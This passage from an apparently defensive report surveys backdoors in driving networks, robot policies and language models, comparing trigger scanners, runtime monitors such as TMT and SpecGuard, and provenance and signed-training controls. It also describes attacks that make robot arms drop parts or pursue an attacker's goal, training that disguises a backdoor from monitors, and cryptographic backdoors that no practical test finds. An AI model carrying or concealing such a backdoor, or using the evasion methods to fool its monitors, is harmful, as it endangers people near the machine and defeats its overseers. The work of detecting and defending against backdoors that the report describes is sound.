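They acknowledge that their method looks only for fixed triggers, and that an attacker who expects it can train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation step on a conceptual trigger, an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to this trigger, and it would not have set off the backdoor.

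The method fails at the first step for a lane detector, because the network outputs lane positions and cannot reproduce its training images. In a robot policy, the method could examine the language part, but a trigger such as a red mug enters through the camera.

Hughes and colleagues took the most direct approach, testing a long list of candidate triggers and ranking them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 set-ups, but the team had put it on the list, among about 24,000 random candidates. A tester of the lane-keeping network would have to think of a yellow barrel with a black cross. The team's three gradient-based search methods, which work roughly like trigger inversion, never found the real trigger. They found strings that get around a model's safeguards in general.

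### Detectors that watch a robot policy

Other tools try to detect a backdoor when it activates, instead of clearing the model in advance. The detector in *TMT* (2026) uses runs without a trigger to learn what a policy's internal representation of its inputs normally looks like and how it changes from one layer of the network to the next. It raises an alarm if either departs too far from normal. The maker needs access to the policy's internals and a set of runs it trusts, but not a clean copy of the policy.

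The team compared eleven detectors on three attacks in simulation. BadVLA makes the arm fail its task. GoBA makes it pursue the attacker's chosen goal when a particular box is in view. DropVLA opens the gripper when the instruction contains the word "carefully" and a red dot appears in the image. The team trained the detectors on three of ten tasks and tested them on the other seven, because a robot in use will face new tasks.

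*TrustVLA* (2026), a competing defence, looks for a small region of the image that drives the policy's behaviour and masks it. In the paper's own tests on two attacks, one of which survives fine-tuning on clean data, the defence reduced attack success while preserving normal performance.

| Attack | Triggered runs caught by *TMT* | Normal runs stopped by *TMT* | Average delay of *TMT*'s alarm | Triggered runs caught by *TrustVLA* | Normal runs stopped by *TrustVLA* |
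|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | 100% | 0.6% | None | 100% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | 83.4% | 8.6% | 0.3 decisions | 18.0% | 50.9% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 5.7 decisions | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Apart from *TMT*, only *TrustVLA* and one other detector caught *BadVLA* reliably, and both did much worse on the other two attacks. Under GoBA, the arm reaches and grasps smoothly, so only the goal looks abnormal. *TrustVLA* stopped more normal runs than triggered ones. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related defence that masks suspicious regions and reconstructs the image without them. Both defences need something in the image to mask, and a trigger such as the arm's own starting position may not provide it.

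*TMT* was much better, but its errors would still matter in a workshop. At the GoBA false-alarm rate, an arm that does 500 jobs a day would stop about 43 times for no reason, and the mechanic would probably ask for the monitor to be removed. The delay in the DropVLA case is worse. Between the trigger's appearance and the average alarm, the policy makes nearly six decisions, each of which can cover several movements, and by then the part may already have fallen on the mechanic's foot.

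Half of the *TMT* detector watches changes between layers, and it learns which layer to watch from a confirmed backdoor incident during a familiar task. The other half, which works from the start, caught only 15.2% of DropVLA runs on unfamiliar tasks. The 73.6% therefore applies to a robot whose backdoor has already been activated at least once. *TMT* also describes the comparison as post-hoc, so it is unclear how much the earlier results shaped it.

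Detection is easier for a robot with a fixed list of tasks. When the detectors had seen normal runs of every task, *TMT* caught 95.4% of GoBA runs and all DropVLA runs, with false alarms of about 1% or less. On a real arm, it caught every GoBA run on two unfamiliar tasks without a false alarm. A much simpler anomaly detector did equally well in that test, so the test may have been easy.

The same study also tested a repair, which trained a copy of each backdoored policy to behave with the trigger in view as the original did without it. Task success with the trigger in view rose from almost zero to between 92% and 96%. The repair requires knowing the trigger, because the training needs pairs of images with and without it.

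An attacker who expects a monitor can train the model so that its internal signals look normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested its detector on a language model disguised in this way. The detector does not depend on those signals, and it identified the triggered inputs perfectly. The disguise can also weaken the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models to match a clean model on clean inputs. The backdoor that made answers hostile survived in most of the smaller models, but the one that removed safeguards mostly failed, with average success of 9% compared with 39% without the disguise.

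These monitors were designed for robot arms or language models. A car constantly encounters unfamiliar scenes, so driving is more like the seven new tasks than the three old ones.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools may not detect every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser and colleagues, proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test.

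The first construction uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature but anyone with the public key can check one. The attacker adds a hidden check to a finished model. If the finest details of an input, such as the last bits of its pixel values, form a valid signature for the rest of the input, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise it behaves as before. A tester who can only supply inputs and read the outputs would have to forge a signature to see anything wrong, which is assumed to be impossible in a reasonable time. The construction works for any model, but someone who can read the model's internals might notice the check.

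The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who can also see the weights and the training data. It applies to a simpler kind of learning, in which the inner part of the model consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the final layer. The attacker chooses numbers that contain a backdoor but that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random ones. The attacker needs to control only the randomness and can otherwise follow the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data.

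The proof doesn't show that the barrel attack is undetectable. The attacker has to be the company that trains the model, because a bribed annotator cannot add a signature check or choose the random numbers. The second construction covers one type of learning, not deep networks in general. A signature in the last bits of an image would also probably not survive a real camera, because light, distance and sensor noise constantly change those bits. This method suits an attacker who can feed data directly to the car or robot better.

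Theorists have since shown that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, if the correct answers follow a simple mathematical rule, such as a linear function of the inputs. Steering from camera images is far more complicated than that. It matters more to engineers that the proof concerns only tests on the model. A steering limiter works the same way whatever the model contains, and a maker that retrains the network with its own random numbers removes what the second attacker needs.

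The proof is therefore a good argument against requiring suppliers to certify "no backdoor", because such a certificate could only mean that certain tests found nothing.

### Provenance records, signed training runs and bills of materials

In a post announcing its scanner, Microsoft says language models need "end-to-end integrity protections from development through deployment". For a learned component, this means evidence about each step, not only the final file.

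If a provenance record names the annotator of each image, an ordinary quality check can produce evidence of an attack. Suppose the audit of 600 images finds three odd barrel labels, and 50 annotators have shared the work equally. If the errors were innocent and independent, the chance that all three came from the same annotator would be 1 in 2,500. An auditor who found that they did would have a reason to pull everything that person labelled.

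Storing such a log costs very little. The main difficulty is that the contractor has to record individual people's work and show it to a customer, which may raise employment and privacy questions. Nobody can reconstruct the log afterwards. The log does not reveal an attacker who supplies honest-looking footage under their real name, as in clean-label poisoning, or an annotator who works under a colleague's account.

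A signed record of the training run covers the next step. Before training, the maker computes hashes of the dataset, code, settings and starting weights, and fixes the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. After training, the computer signs a statement linking all of these to the hash of the resulting weights. If someone swaps the weights or alters the training program, the hashes no longer match. If the customer chooses the seed, a dishonest trainer also cannot control the random choices.

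This takes some engineering work and a locked-down training environment. Large training jobs on graphics processors don't give identical weights each time, so anyone who wants to check a signed run by repeating it also has to make training repeatable, which usually slows it down. Suppliers may refuse to open their process to this extent. The record of a signed run would also be accurate if the training data were poisoned, as in the barrel case, where every hash would be correct.

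A bill of materials for AI lists what went into the component, including datasets, pre-trained models, training libraries and labelling models, with their versions and suppliers. It is the cheapest of these records to produce, and it is useful mainly after a backdoor has been discovered. Once one network has swerved at a barrel, for example, the maker can look up every other network that used labels from the same firm or was built on the same backbone, including those in other vehicle types. The list gives no warning before then, and it is only as complete and accurate as the suppliers' own lists.

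### Retraining, second models and outside testers

A maker that distrusts its labels can have someone else relabel the images and then retrain the network. At one minute per image, relabelling 100,500 images takes about 1,675 hours, or roughly ten months for one person, plus the cost of a training run. That isn't much for a safety-critical network. Retraining on the new labels would remove the barrel attack but not a clean-label attack. It would also leave any backdoor in the backbone, and replacing the backbone costs far more because backbones train on much larger datasets.

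A maker updating a network can use a check that needs less computation. Before retraining, it can run the network already on the road over the newly labelled images, which takes one pass through the data. The old network steers straight past the barrels, so its output differs from all 500 new labels, and an engineer who sorts the differences by type of scene should notice them quickly. The check fails if the old network already has the backdoor or if the new labels are correct.

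Two independently sourced networks can also be compared while the car is driving. If one network steers hard left at the barrel and the other goes straight, the car can slow down or hand over to the driver. Reviewing such disagreements afterwards is less practical, because two networks without backdoors that are each right on 98% of images, with independent errors, disagree on about 39,000 images in a million. A check in the car would have to look for a disagreement that lasts over many consecutive images. The maker also pays for a second supplier, a second validation and a more powerful computer in every car.

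*SpecGuard* (2026) tests this kind of comparison on language models. It checks a large model's output against the guesses of a small "draft" model, which many systems already run to predict the larger model's next words. When a backdoor activates in the larger model, the draft's guesses stop matching its output. In the main tests, at most 0.3% of triggered inputs looked normal. But if the draft has learned the same trigger, the two agree on the malicious output and the detector may miss the backdoor. As with redundant sensors, a shared labelling firm or backbone could give two lane-keeping networks the same trigger, so a maker needs provenance records to know whether its second network is independent.

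The last option is to ask an outside team to search for triggers. Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated "AI Red Team" or a certification body test models before anyone uses them in critical systems. The team could insert objects into road images and see which ones change the steering. With 1,000 kinds of object, 20 colours and 50 markings, there are a million candidates. Testing each on 100 road images, at 1,000 images a second, would take about 28 hours. That is practical, and it could find the yellow barrel if the markings include crosses. Testing all pairs of these objects would take about 1,600 years, so the team could find a trigger that needs two particular objects together only if they guessed what kind to look for.

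Industries such as smartcards already use independent security evaluation. Wooderson lists the usual complaints that it is slow and expensive, is hard to scale to the variety of automotive systems, and requires suppliers to disclose intellectual property. But several companies can share the cost of evaluating a common part. One backdoor search could serve every maker that buys the same backbone, although each would have to repeat some of it after fine-tuning.

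A maker can also measure how well the outside team detects backdoors, much as TrojAI's test teams did. It fine-tunes 20 copies of its network, plants different backdoors in ten of them and asks the team to identify those ten. If the team finds nine and wrongly flags one clean copy, the maker has a rough detection rate for its own kind of network, which is more relevant than a published figure for language models. The exercise requires 20 training runs and doesn't measure how well the team would detect kinds of triggers the maker didn't think to plant.

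### Controls at each entry point

The matrix compares what the documents require with additional steps a maker could take. The ISO entries are based on public previews, drafts and, for ISO/SAE 21434, an unofficial transcription, so the full texts may require more.

| Entry point | Controls required | Further controls available | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | ISO/PAS 8800: dataset requirements and checks. Regulation 155: management of supplier risks | Record of each image's source; retraining with one supplier left out at a time; a cap on any one source's share | Correctly labelled poison, spread over several sources |
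| Labels | ISO/PAS 8800: the same checks, usually with an error limit the team sets. Regulation 155: risks from service providers | Two annotators at different firms; a log for each annotator; planted false labels to test the checks | Collusion, or a backdoored labelling model that both firms use |
| Pre-trained model | ISO/SAE 21434: sufficient documentation, or extra work to fill the gaps. For robots, due diligence under the Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027 | Signed training record from the publisher; backdoor scan; outside trigger search; a backbone trained in-house | A trigger outside the search that survives fine-tuning |
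| Training tools | ISO/SAE 21434: management of tools. ISO 26262: confidence in tools | Signed training run with a seed chosen by someone else; a second run with different tools; full tests on the compressed network | Tampering in a library that both sets of tools share |
| Update | Regulations 155 and 156: secure delivery and an assessment of effects | The old network run over the new labels; the controls above for all new data; release to a few cars first | Correctly labelled poison, or a trigger the attacker holds back until every car has the update |

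The pre-trained model remains the hardest case. A maker who downloads a backbone from an unknown publisher has only the scan and the trigger search left, and both depend on guessing roughly what the attacker did. Buying a backbone with a signed training record, or training one in-house, costs more at the start, but these are the only options in that row that give the maker evidence about how the model was trained.
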